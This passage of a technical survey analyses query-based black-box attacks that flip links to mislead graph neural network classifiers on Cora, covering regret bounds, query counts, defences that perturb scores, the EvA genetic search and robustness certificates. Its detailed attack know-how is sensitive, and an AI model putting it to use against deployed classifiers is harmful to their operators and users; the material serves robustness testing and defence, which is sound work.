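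Nikolaou and Terzi were the first to achieve √T regret for all monotone submodular functions with a polynomial-time method. On Cora, their bound becomes the lowest in the table after about 17 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method keeps a single probability distribution over the links. In most rounds, the attacker draws B links from it, with repeats allowed, and changes the ones she has drawn. The further the damage falls short of 1, the more she reduces the probabilities of those links. In the remaining rounds (4% of the total for B = 5), she draws fewer links so that she can estimate how much a link adds to a smaller set. The regret bound holds despite these rounds because five draws guarantee 67% of the best damage and the bound requires only 63%.

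Because the method draws links with repeats, it can miss good links even after the attacker has learned which are best. If each of the best five links has a probability of 20%, five draws include all five less than 4% of the time, and 3.4 of them on average. This may be one reason why the method did worse than some older ones in experiments. The method of Streeter and Golovin had lower approximate regret on two of three test problems with at most 100 items, despite its weaker bound. An attacker could avoid repeats at the end by testing the five most likely links together.

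The √T bound is compatible with a result of Tajdini and colleagues, who proved that regret must grow at least like T^(2/3) over a wide range of T when answers are noisy, because they measured regret differently. They compared against the set that a greedy method with small errors would find, whose value can be much higher than 63% of the optimum. They chose this stricter measure because a poor method can have low approximate regret. If the best and worst sets have similar values, even random choice can have approximate regret of zero or less.

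The same effect can occur in an attack. Suppose the best set does 0.52 of damage, and the attacker always picks sets that do 0.35. The loss never falls below 0.06, so she never succeeds. But her approximate regret compares her damage with 63% of 0.52, or about 0.33, so it is negative and keeps falling.

### Whether attack losses have this structure

The best-known evidence for submodular damage comes from text classifiers. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei et al., 2019) defines the value of a set of word positions as the most damage the attacker can do by replacing words at some or all of them. This value is monotone because the attacker can leave any word unchanged. The paper proves that it is also submodular for some simplified networks, such as convolutional networks whose word windows do not overlap. Such networks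 often keep only the strongest signal from any window, so if one replacement produces a signal of 0.3, another that produces 0.2 adds nothing.

The proof establishes the 63% guarantee for greedy attacks on these networks, but ordinary text classifiers do not meet its conditions. Later attacks such as PivotAttack also look for groups of words that act together, although PivotAttack still builds each group greedily.

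*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) considers only the corner points of the permitted region for images, where each pixel is raised or lowered by the maximum amount. The method treats the raised pixels as a set and improves it by greedily adding and removing blocks of pixels. This kind of search has a guarantee if the objective is submodular, but the paper does not prove submodularity for real networks.

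In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) called this the best attack of its kind at the time and then improved on it with evolution strategies, which rely on random variation and selection and do not assume submodularity. Their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images against Inception v3 with 630 queries on average, about 90 fewer than the earlier attack. The success of corner points is weak evidence of structure, because every convex function on a box, not just a linear one, has a maximum at a corner, however strongly its variables interact.

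*Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) relies on a linear approximation of the loss. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, the loss changes by about ε(q_1 g_1 + … + q_N g_N), where g is the gradient and each q_u is +1 or −1. Each sign contributes separately, so an attacker can flip a group of signs, keep the flip if the loss changes in the desired direction, and continue with smaller groups. Meunier and colleagues describe this as reducing the search from exponential to linear size. The results were the best available when the paper first appeared in 2019, but the corner-point attack soon produced better ones.

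This approximation is good for images because the steps are small. A link can only be flipped whole, and a loss that is almost linear near the original input need not be linear across a whole flip. For graphs, the interacting pairs of links mentioned earlier are direct evidence against linearity. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found them by picking random pairs of possible link changes at nodes in Cora-ML and comparing the joint effect of each pair with the effect of each change alone. For every node, they found several cases of misleading gradients or reversed joint effects, but they did not report how common each kind was. The links in each pair share an endpoint, as in the running example, so the attacker in that example can make changes of this kind.

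| Observed effect on the loss | Linear loss | Submodular loss | Submodular damage | Monotone damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each change lowers it, both together raise it | ruled out | ruled out | possible | ruled out |
| each change raises it, both together lower it | ruled out | possible | ruled out | ruled out |

A single pair of either kind rules out both a linear loss and monotone damage. If both kinds occur for the same target, none of the guarantees in this section applies exactly. If only monotonicity fails, weaker guarantees are still available. Tajdini and colleagues cite a method by Fourati and colleagues with approximate regret of order N · T^(2/3), measured against half the best value, but the method assumes no budget.

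Some interactions come from the choice of loss, not the network. With two classes, the margin loss tanh(d/2) is not linear in the score difference d. Suppose d starts at 4 and two changes each lower it by 1.5. The first lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.39, so the changes seem to reinforce each other even though their effects on the score difference add up. An attacker who receives probabilities can remove this distortion by using log p_y − log p_k, which equals the score difference between the true class y and another class k.

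A tester can check for the remaining interactions directly. She picks a random set S and two further links u and w, and computes

L(S + u + w) − L(S + u) − L(S + w) + L(S).

The second difference of the loss is always zero for a linear loss, never positive for a submodular loss, and never negative for submodular damage. Each check takes four queries, and one clear violation disproves the property. If an attacker finds no violation in 300 random checks, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the combinations she sampled from violate it. But a loss with one hidden set of five links would almost certainly pass all 300 checks and look linear.

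## Turning a regret bound into a number of queries

Even when a loss has enough structure for a valid regret bound, a tester still has to work out what the bound implies about a single attack. Suppose two attackers each send 50 queries about the same paper in Cora, whose best set of links has a loss of −0.11. The first attacker gets a loss of 0.41 from 49 sets and −0.11 from the other. Her regret is 49 × 0.52 ≈ 25.5, and she succeeds. The second attacker gets a loss of 0.01 from every set. Her regret is 50 × 0.12 = 6, but she fails. An attacker needs only one success, but regret also counts every failed try, so the method with the lower regret can be the worse attack.

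### Simple regret

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied learners who explore for some number of rounds and then recommend one arm. The simple regret is the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the recommended arm. The cumulative regret, which we have so far called "regret", is the total of the gaps for the arms pulled in all rounds. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment matters, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it finally sells. A robustness test is more like the cosmetics example, because a failed try only uses up a query.

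Low cumulative regret limits simple regret if the learner picks one of her rounds at random and recommends the arm from that round, because her expected simple regret then equals her expected average regret. Sublinear regret does not guarantee that the arm from the last round is good. Wang and colleagues argue that with sublinear regret the vector from round T is close to optimal when T is large, and their attack returns that vector. But suppose an attacker plays the best vector in every round except rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when she plays one with a loss of 0.41. Her regret is about 0.52√T, which is sublinear, but if she stops after 10,000 rounds, her last vector fails because 10,000 is a square.

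In the opposite direction, Bubeck and colleagues proved that when rewards are random, a method with lower cumulative regret must eventually have higher simple regret in the worst case. To keep cumulative regret logarithmic, a learner has to give up on a bad-looking arm after roughly log T tries. If the best arm succeeds half the time, the chance that its first 3 ln T tries all fail is about T^(−2.1). The learner's chance of a wrong final choice therefore falls only like a power of T, whereas it falls exponentially if the learner tries all arms equally often.

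In the spam example, where the two worse edits have gaps of 0.1 and 0.4, testing each edit 1,000 times gives a cumulative regret of 500. Choosing the edit with the best observed average then gives an expected simple regret below 0.00001. This comparison applies to the long run, and Bubeck and colleagues found that with a moderate number of rounds, methods built for low cumulative regret can also make the better final choice.

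If the model is fixed and its answers are exact, an attacker cannot be unlucky in this way, because a single query gives the loss of a set. She can explore as widely as she likes and return the best set she has tried.

### From average regret to a success

Let −m be the margin loss of the best permitted perturbation. The average loss is then −m plus the average regret, so once the average regret is below m, the average loss is negative and at least one query must have succeeded. A query can also succeed while the average regret is above m. The first attacker above succeeded with an average regret of 0.51, although m was 0.11.

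Lattimore gives a general formula. If the regret is at most A · T^p, the average regret falls to m after about (A/m)^(1/(1 − p)) queries. The number of queries grows as the fourth power of A/m for a bound of order T^(3/4), and as the square for √T. Halving an attack's best margin therefore multiplies the number of queries needed by 16 under the first bound and by four under the second.

Most theorems limit only the expected regret, so a single run can still do badly. Since no query has a loss below −m, the average regret is never negative, and by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches m is at most its expected value divided by m. An expected average of m/2 therefore gives at least a 50% chance of success. For 99% in a single run, the attacker would need an expected average of m/100. Under the T^(3/4) bound, that takes 100⁴, or 100 million, times as many queries as an average of m.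 Seven separate runs with a 50% chance each take only 7 × 16 = 112 times as many, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 99%. Lattimore describes restarts of this kind, with an extra step for choosing among the results when answers are noisy. The 2026 theorem of Bakhtiari and colleagues already holds with high probability, so their method does not need restarts.

The attacker does not know m, so she cannot tell in advance how long to run the attack. For a tester, the formula is more useful in reverse. If the regret bound holds and the attack still fails after T queries, m is at most the bound on average regret. With a bound of 0.5, the tester would know that no permitted perturbation has a margin below −0.5, but the paper could still be vulnerable to one with a margin of −0.11.

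### Query counts for Cora

For the sake of the calculation, suppose that the model accepts fractional links, that the relaxed loss is convex and Lipschitz, and that every constant in the bounds is 1. After 50 queries, the √N · T^(3/4) bound allows an average regret of

√2,708 / 50^(1/4) ≈ 19.6.

The margin loss has a range of only 2, so no method could do that badly. The bound first drops below 2 after about 458,000 queries. The table shows the number of queries at which each bound on average regret falls to m. The extreme case is m = 1, where the best perturbation makes the model certain of a wrong class.

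| Bound on regret | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √N · T^(3/4), one answer per round | 7.3 million queries | 117 million | 50 billion |
| N^(3/2) √T, one answer per round | 20 billion queries | 79 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| √(NT), two answers per round | 2,708 rounds | 10,832 rounds | 224,000 rounds |
| Linear loss | 2,709 queries | 2,709 | 2,709 |

The first bound does not guarantee success in fewer than 7.3 million queries, even for the most vulnerable paper in Cora. At 1,000 queries a second, 117 million queries take 33 hours and 50 billion take a year and seven months. For a linear loss, m makes no difference, because the attacker learns the whole loss and then needs one more query to try the best set.

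Setting the constants to 1 understates the number of queries the one-answer method needs. With the actual size and shape of the relaxed set, the constant in the bound of Flaxman and colleagues is about 100 times as large, which multiplies the number of queries by about 100 million. The count for m = 0.5 becomes roughly 10¹⁶, about ten times the number of sets of five links, so an attacker would have a better guarantee from trying every set.

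The two-answer bound has a smaller constant, of order C_L · R, which is about 0.5 for the lowest C_L that the example losses allow and 4.5 if C_L is 2. However, the bound depends on extremely precise answers. In the method that Yu and colleagues analyse, the theoretical value of δ is 1/(2N²TR) when the gradient's Lipschitz constant is 1. For 10,832 rounds on Cora, that is about 3 × 10^(−12), so a model that reports probabilities to six decimal places would nearly always give the same answer on both sides of the centre.

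Lattimore lists attacks on image classifiers among the possible uses of this theory, but calls many of the listed applications "aspirational rather than truly practical". These query counts also don't include the effect of rounding, which can make a successful attack on a citation graph fail.

### A lower bound for noisy answers

In July 2026, Rajaraman and Han showed that the large one-answer counts are not simply the result of weak proofs, at least when answers are noisy. They considered convex losses with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every answer. If the number of queries n is between d² and d^(10/3), every method has a regret of at least a constant times √d · n^(3/4) on some such loss. This lower bound matches the 2005 upper bound. For d = 2,708, the range is from 7.3 million to about 280 billion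 queries. For larger n, the regret must grow at least like d^(4/3) √n. Rajaraman and Han guided two AI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which developed the construction and the proof.

They also proved a lower bound on simple regret, so a cleverer final choice does not avoid the problem. To come within ε of the lowest loss, a learner needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ queries if ε is at least d^(−1/4), which is 0.14 here. For ε = 0.5, this is again 117 million. For smaller ε, the learner needs on the order of d^(5/2)/ε² queries. At ε = 0.11, this is 32 billion, not far below the 50 billion in the table.

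The hard losses in the proof split the input into two halves. For each setting of the first half, a hidden matrix determines the one correct setting of the second. The loss is a smoothed version of the larger of two quantities. One is steep and measures how far the second half is from its correct setting. The other is a shallow bowl whose lowest point is the target the learner must find in the first half. The inputs at which the second half is nearly correct form a narrow tube, and the learner can get information about the bowl only from queries inside that tube.

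In the smoothed maximum log(e^p + e^q) − log 2, where p is the steep part and q the bowl, a large p masks changes in q. Inside the tube, at p = 0, lowering q from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers the result by 0.2. Outside the tube, at p = 10, the same change lowers it by only 0.00002, which is too little to detect through the noise. The learner therefore has to find the tube before looking for the target. A rough map of the tube takes few queries, but the learner must then either work with weak signals or often query outside the tube. A precise map takes many queries. The lower bound comes from the best compromise between these two problems.

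For large n, the upper bound of Bakhtiari and colleagues is of order d^(3/2) √n. It exceeds this lower bound by a factor of d^(1/6), or 3.7 for Cora, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rajaraman and Han conjecture that the upper bound has the right order. Their hidden-tube losses cannot prove the conjecture, because they also found a method whose regret on those losses matches their lower bound up to logarithms.

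The result does not carry over directly to an attack on a fixed graph network, because the network's outputs have no noise. Without noise, a change of 0.00002 is as easy to detect as one of 0.2, provided the model reports enough decimal places, so the two-answer bound can be much lower than the noisy lower bound without contradicting it.

Regret also depends on the shape of the permitted set. For noisy linear losses on the ball, the best possible regret is of order d√n, ignoring logarithms. For choosing five links on Cora, the method with regret √(NT log K), where K is the number of permitted sets, improves on that by a factor of about nine. The relaxed set S, whose entries add up to at most five, is much thinner than a ball in most directions, so the hidden-tube argument might fail there, and noisy convex losses on S could be easier than the lower bound suggests.

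### What a defender can change

This lower bound applies when a defender adds noise to the scores. For m = 0.5, again with all constants set to 1 and a ball as the permitted set, the attacker needs 117 million queries instead of 10,832 rounds. But noise with a standard deviation of 1 would make a margin between −1 and 1 useless to everyone. With a standard deviation of 0.1, each answer carries as much information as 100 of the noisier ones, so the lower bound could be up to 100 times smaller, or 1.2 million queries.

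If the model returns only labels, the loss has just two values, one for failure and one for success. Two nearby queries then nearly always give the same loss, so comparing them reveals nothing about the slope. The loss also jumps at the boundary between classes, so it has no Lipschitz constant on fractional inputs and the regret bounds do not apply. Wang and colleagues left this case to future work. Label-only attacks on images exist, but according to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), they take thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores. Returning only labels also hides the model's confidence from honest users, so a doctor could not tell a diagnosis at 51% from one at 99%.

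A query limit caps T. With 1,000 queries, none of the bounds in the table guarantees a success on Cora, even for m = 1. Wang and colleagues nevertheless reported success rates above 80% with 50 queries, so the lack of a guarantee does not make the model safe. In experiments on images, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed 1,000 queries per image, and Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000. Against undefended classifiers of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10, the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 98% of images under the lower limit and 100% under the higher one. The successful attacks took about 200 queries on average in both cases, so a limit has to be far below 1,000 to make much difference. A limit that low would also block legitimate customers who need many queries, such as a bank that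 scores thousands of loan applications a day.

A service can lower T for attackers alone by detecting related queries. In the running example, every query is about the same paper, and any two perturbation vectors differ in at most ten places. Honest users seldom send hundreds of inputs that similar. If a detector stops an attack after k queries, the relevant bound is the one at T = k, whatever the general limit is. However, detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a service has a million sessions a month, of which ten are attacks, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It then interrupts about 1,000 honest users to catch at most ten attackers. Dashtbani and colleagues assume no such detection in their attack figures. Their attacker may query the same input repeatedly, limited only by the total number of queries.

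A model that takes only whole links can also reject fractional inputs. The convex bounds then no longer apply to the attack, and honest users are unaffected.

### Measured effects and their cost

Javeri and colleagues compared several defences that alter the scores. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which two attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries, and the accuracy lost on unaltered images. The last column, measured on ImageNet, is the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities, averaged over 1,000 images. For a single image, this sum can be at most 2. Logits are the class scores that the model's final step turns into probabilities.

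| Defence | Bandit attack | Square Attack | Accuracy lost (points) | Average change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | – | – |
| Noise added to the image | 41% | 81% | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Noise added to the logits | 48% | 64% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 25% | 47% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Reversed slopes (AAA) | 38% | 43% | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Gradient Confusion | 28% | 31% | 0 | 0.58 |

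None of these attacks adapts to the defence, so the figures show the protection at its best.

Random scaling, the method of Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all logits by a new random factor for every query, here between 0.5 and 10. With two classes and a logit difference of 1, the true margin is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46, but the attacker may see anything from 0.24 to almost 1.00 for the same input. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so it preserves accuracy but does little against attacks that use only labels.

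Gradient Confusion, the method of Javeri and colleagues, chooses scores whose apparent gradient points away from the true one, without changing the predicted class. If the two gradients are 50° apart, a very small step in a random direction appears to have the opposite of its true effect in 50/180 ≈ 28% of cases. In a test on ten ImageNet images, many of the angles were close to 50°. A regret bound assumes that errors in the gradient estimates cancel out on average, but these do not, because they are systematic rather than random.

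In the table, every defence reduced the success of the bandit attack by at least half. Dashtbani and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries. Slight noise in the image reduced the bandit attack's success from 100% to 47%, but Square Attack still succeeded on 90% of images and NES on 96%. The bandit attack updates its gradient guess after every pair of answers, which may make it unusually sensitive to misleading differences between them. On ImageNet with noise added to the logits, however, it did slightly better than NES, succeeding on 82% of images compared with 78%.

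The attacks that still succeed tend to need few queries. Successful runs of Square Attack against Gradient Confusion took 11 queries on average. With that average, at most about 11% of them can have needed more than 100, so lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 would stop few of them.

Defenses can reduce accuracy or the quality of the scores for honest users. Stronger noise in the image lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. Random scaling did not lower accuracy, but it raised the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 2.7% to 4.0%. AAA lowered this error to 2.2%. Gradient Confusion changed the ImageNet scores most. Its average change of 0.58 exceeds the method's own limit of 0.5, probably because it rescales the scores after applying the limit.

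The ranking of the defences by distortion depends on the test. Dashtbani and colleagues found that random scaling distorted CIFAR-10 scores less on average than either kind of noise, but in Javeri and colleagues' ImageNet results, it distorted scores more than both. A defender should therefore measure the distortion on her own model and data.

These experiments all used images, and noise may protect a graph network less well. An image attack often compares two almost identical inputs, while an attacker on Cora has to change whole links. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin, and a small step in an image lowers the true loss by 0.001, a comparison of two answers gets the direction wrong 49% of the time. With the same noise, if a new link lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.30, as in the earlier example, the comparison is wrong only 6% of the time.

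## Comparing bandit attacks with other searches

A tester can learn little from regret bounds about what a bandit attack can do with a few hundred queries, so she has to find out by experiment. A bandit method takes more work to program and tune than a random search, and is worth the extra work only if it finds more damaging inputs with the same number of queries.

### Designing a fair test

Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments because they noticed that many papers test a new graph attack under better conditions than the attacks it is compared with. In 19 of 45 tests on defended models, their naive baseline, which picks links by degree and features, misled the model more often than any of the published attacks.

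In a fair test, every method has the same permitted changes, budget B and number of queries T. Every call to the model counts as a query, even if the attacker uses the output only to train a policy or estimate a gradient. Random search must also get T tries, all drawn from changes that can affect the target. If 3% of the sets of changes work for each target, 50 random tries succeed 78% of the time, as in the earlier table. A bandit attack that succeeds on 70% of targets with 50 queries would then do worse than random search.

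Each method should return the best input it has queried, because the last one may be worse. The tester should also plot the success rate against the number of queries, since the method that leads after 50 queries may trail after 5,000.

Tuning matters for the victim network as well as for the attacks. Many studies attack a network with fixed settings, although anyone deploying one would first tune it on validation data. When Ngo and colleagues tuned their networks for Cora and Citeseer this way, the networks generally became easier to attack. Each average covers 750 attacks, from five random splits of the data, three training runs per split and 50 targets per run.

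Small differences in success rate can easily be due to chance. If an attack succeeds on 80% of all targets, its measured rate on 100 random ones has a standard error of four percentage points. Repeating the attack on the same 100 targets does not reduce this error. It helps to give both methods the same targets and count those on which only one succeeds. If the bandit alone succeeds on 12 and random search alone on 4, two equally good methods would still show a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

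The data split can also hide a weakness. In the usual setup for Cora, the network trains on the whole graph, including the test papers but not their labels. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a model could then become perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph and ignoring later changes, so they keep the test papers out of the training graph.

### Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation

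Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack learns a policy for changing links one at a time. The policy picks one end of a link and then the other, so in a graph of N nodes it scores about 2N options per change instead of N². It receives a reward only after the last change, which is 1 if the label has changed and −1 otherwise. With label feedback, this attack reduced accuracy on Cora to 71.2%, the same accuracy that their genetic search reached with score feedback.

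However, the attacker could only delete a single link, and exhaustive search did slightly better. In a graph as sparse as Cora, trying every permitted deletion probably takes far fewer queries than the genetic search, which tests 100 candidates in each of ten rounds. The random baseline, which left accuracy at 78.5%, deleted a link without using any of the model's answers, so the comparison does not show how well a random search would do with the same number of queries.

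The learned policy is more useful when the attacker cannot query the model about her real targets. On a second set of papers, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0% without further queries. Random deletion lowered it to 78.4%, and exhaustive search lowered it to 70.8%. A fair count of the policy's queries would still include those used to train it.

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, attacked models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that takes little compute to the results of earlier queries and uses it to choose the next one. Their method, GRABNEL, works in four steps.

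1. It describes each altered graph by counts of local patterns, which record what kinds of neighbours each kind of node has.
2. A linear regression on these counts predicts the attack's success and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A genetic search looks for the most promising altered graph, using the regression in place of the victim. This takes no queries.
4. The attacker queries the victim about that graph and updates the regression.

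In GRABNEL, the attacker tries one more link change at each stage and keeps the best one before going on, though she can reverse it later. The method estimates the effect of untried graphs from results on similar ones, unlike a bandit that treats every set of link changes as a separate arm.

The attacker could flip up to 0.03n² links in a graph with n nodes and make 40 queries per permitted flip, up to a total of 20,000. For a graph with 40 nodes, that means 48 flips and 1,920 queries. The table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on three datasets after each attack.

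| Attack | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Random search | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% |
| Genetic search | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% |
| Gradient attack (reads weights) | 39.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| GRABNEL | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% |

Random search achieved 86% of GRABNEL's reduction in accuracy on PROTEINS, but only 29% on COLLAB, whose graphs are larger. Part of GRABNEL's advantage comes from adding changes one at a time, which the random and genetic searches in the table did not do. When Wan and colleagues removed the regression and chose each change at random, the result was "a very strong baseline" for the final success rate, although the full method needed fewer queries and fewer changes. A bandit attack that builds sets step by step should therefore be compared with a random search that does the same.

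### A genetic search on whole links

EvA, the attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, keeps a population of 1,024 candidates, each a list of link changes. It starts with random lists and runs for 500 rounds. In each round, it draws candidates two at a time and makes the better of each pair a parent. It then splices the parents' lists together and replaces about 1% of the entries with random links. Each new link must involve a paper that the attack has not yet succeeded on. Every candidate consists of whole links, so the attack needs no relaxation or rounding.

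Its main tests attack many papers at once. CoraML, a relative of Cora, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, and the attack targets the 281 papers in the test set. About 1,500 links touch these papers, and the budget is a percentage of that number. The table shows how accurately a graph convolutional network classified the targets; its accuracy was 81.1% before the attack. PRBCD is the relaxed gradient attack of Geisler and colleagues.

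| Budget | Link changes (approx.) | EvA | PRBCD | Genetic search of Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 74.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| 5% | 76 | 53.0% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 152 | 42.0% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 303 | 35.4% | 47.2% | 63.3% |

At a budget of 5%, EvA's 76 link changes caused about 79 additional errors, while PRBCD caused about 41. The lead of about 11 points that Akhondzadeh and colleagues report is an average over all their experiments, which also covered Citeseer, Pubmed, two networks of Amazon products and Ogbn-Arxiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 papers.

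EvA improves on the older genetic search mostly because it optimises accuracy directly. With cross-entropy as the objective and links drawn from the whole graph, the search reduced the network's accuracy to 78.9% at a budget of 5%. Restricting the search to useful links lowered this to 72.5%, optimising accuracy directly lowered it to 54.0%, and making both changes lowered it to 53.0%. Cross-entropy can still increase when the search does further damage to papers the network already misclassifies, so the search wastes link changes on them.

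This advantage disappears when there is only one target, as in the running example. Accuracy is then either 0 or 1, so all unsuccessful sets get the same score and the genetic search becomes random. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore used a version of the margin loss for single targets. With up to ten changes allowed per target on CoraML, EvA failed on 2 papers, compared with 16 for PRBCD.

With only one change allowed, though, PRBCD did better than EvA. An exhaustive search would have done at least as well as either, because a target in CoraML has only 2,809 possible links. If EvA used its default settings, its random start and mutations would draw about 6,100 links, but with so many repeats that they would miss about 11% of the possible links, even though the attack evaluates 512,000 candidates. Keeping a simple record of past queries would avoid the repeats.

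### How many queries EvA needs

The default settings require 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 model evaluations per attack, about 10,000 times the 50 queries that Wang and colleagues allowed. At 1,000 queries a second, the attack takes under nine minutes if the model labels all 281 papers in one answer, but 40 hours (144 million queries) if each answer covers only one paper. On Ogbn-Arxiv, the attack splits the targets into 98 groups and makes about 1.3 million evaluations.

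EvA can evaluate its whole population in one pass by joining the altered graphs into one large graph. This saves time for a tester who owns the model, but for anyone else each altered graph is still a separate query. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations can be unrealistic, and leave a version that needs fewer evaluations to future work.

With 50 queries, EvA would test less than 5% of its random initial population, and the older genetic search would be halfway through its first generation. Both would effectively be random search. A comparison at 50 queries therefore needs a genetic search tuned for that limit, perhaps with ten candidates and five rounds.

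### What the relaxation costs

EvA's results show that PRBCD, which relaxes the links, can fall far short of the optimum. With a 5% budget on CoraML, the best set of changes lowers accuracy by at least 13.5 points more than the set PRBCD found. The relaxation may not explain the whole gap, because EvA and PRBCD also differ in other ways.

- **Objective:** EvA minimises accuracy itself, while PRBCD uses a margin loss. EvA was somewhat less effective with a margin loss than with accuracy.
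- **Computing:** PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps, compared with EvA's 512,000 evaluations. On Pubmed, the two performed similarly when each had less than a minute. EvA improved with more time and memory, but PRBCD hardly did.
- **Candidates:** PRBCD considers a random block of 500,000 links at a time, out of 3.9 million possible links in CoraML. EvA draws only links that touch its targets.

PRBCD did not improve with more computation, which is consistent with a misleading relaxation, since extra steps would only bring it closer to the wrong solution. But on Ogbn-Arxiv, PRBCD improved considerably when it attacked the targets in small groups while still using fractional links, so at least part of its shortfall there came from how it searched.

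The gap also depends on the data split. When the network was trained on the whole CoraML graph, EvA and two gradient attacks all reduced accuracy to between 56.1% and 57.4% at a budget of 20%. With the test papers held out of training, EvA reduced accuracy by almost 12 points more than PRBCD at the same budget. The 11-point figure therefore measures the difference between two complete attacks under particular conditions, not how much relaxation weakens attacks in general.

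A tester could isolate the effect by giving both attacks the same loss function and the same number of model evaluations. The tester could also record the relaxed attack's loss immediately before and after rounding. The difference is how much rounding changes the loss on that model. The worst-case bound, C_L√B, can greatly overstate this change.

### Guarantees and practical evidence

A genetic search has no useful bound on how long it takes. If its mutations can produce every permitted set, it will eventually find the best one, but so will random search. When a genetic search fails after 512,000 evaluations, the tester cannot infer how damaging the best set is. A valid regret bound would limit the best margin, as the previous section showed, though often only after an impractical number of queries.

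The theory of bandit attacks is much more developed than the evidence that they beat simple searches. EvA's comparisons do not include a bandit attack, and those of Wang and colleagues do not include a genetic search. The best evidence for bandits comes from data other than graphs. For example, FEAT-B was more efficient than greedy search on categorical data, but the greedy search in that comparison was unusually inefficient.

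Recent black-box attacks on graphs have used other approaches. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to attack graph networks that take text features from a language model. It adds nodes, choosing both their text features and their links, and outperformed 12 other attacks on five datasets. The query-free attack in *Blackknife* trains its own model on the links, features and labels of a batch of targets, then rewires links without changing how many each target has. *PEANUT* (2026) also adds nodes, but computes their links directly from the vectors that the network's final layer assigns to existing nodes.

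Success rate alone is not enough to rank these attacks, because they rely on different information. An attacker who can see final-layer vectors has information that a prediction service normally hides, and an attacker who sends no queries may need labels that other attackers don't. A tester should compare a bandit attack with methods that use the same information, and treat the others as separate threats.

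### Bounding the damage from the other side

Even a strong attack shows only that some inputs are vulnerable. Combining it with robustness certificates, such as a verifier's proofs that other inputs are safe, gives lower and upper bounds on the number of vulnerable inputs. Suppose an attack succeeds on 35 of 100 papers and certificates prove 50 others safe. A perfect attack would then succeed on between 35 and 50 papers, so this one found at least 70% of the vulnerable papers.

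Exact verifiers can close the gap between the lower and upper bounds. The verifier in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* encodes the permitted changes and the network as constraints, then uses a solver to search for a change that alters the label. It first checks only the last layer. If no values within the computed bounds can alter the label there, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the verifier adds the preceding layer and repeats the check. With up to two deletions and a network that sums over neighbours, it settled every case on Cora within 40 seconds.

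The same tool can produce attacks. In a fraud-detection network built from Amazon data, changing only the length of a username was enough to change the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested. The tool can handle only a moderate number of changeable links, so the tests that allowed new links drew them from a small sample. A certificate for that sample does not cover an attacker who can choose any of Cora's 2,708 papers. Lu and colleagues' program is faster, but it does not produce a proof that another program can check.

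Randomised smoothing can certify larger models, although it certifies a modified version of them. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies the target in each, and returns the most common class. In one test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed each existing link from a copy with probability 0.4 and added each missing link with probability 0.001.

Suppose an attacker deletes a link that 60% of the copies contain, so that almost none contain it afterwards. In the worst case, all the copies with the link vote for the winning class, which loses those votes after the deletion. To keep a majority, the class must also win at least half of the copies without the link, so its original share must be at least 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80%. For three deletions, the same argument requires an original share of at least 1 − 0.4³/2 ≈ 97%.

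Additions are much harder to certify at these settings. An added link appears in 60% of the copies, compared with 0.1% before. A class that wins every copy without the link is then guaranteed only 40% of the votes, so it needs an original share of about 99.92% to be safe. Nearly all random five-link sets on Cora consist of additions, so a certificate against deletions would be of little use against them.

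The certificate also applies only to the graph the defender receives. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to change links so that fewer predictions met the threshold for three deletions. The smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same, so testing the model on labelled papers would not have revealed the attack.

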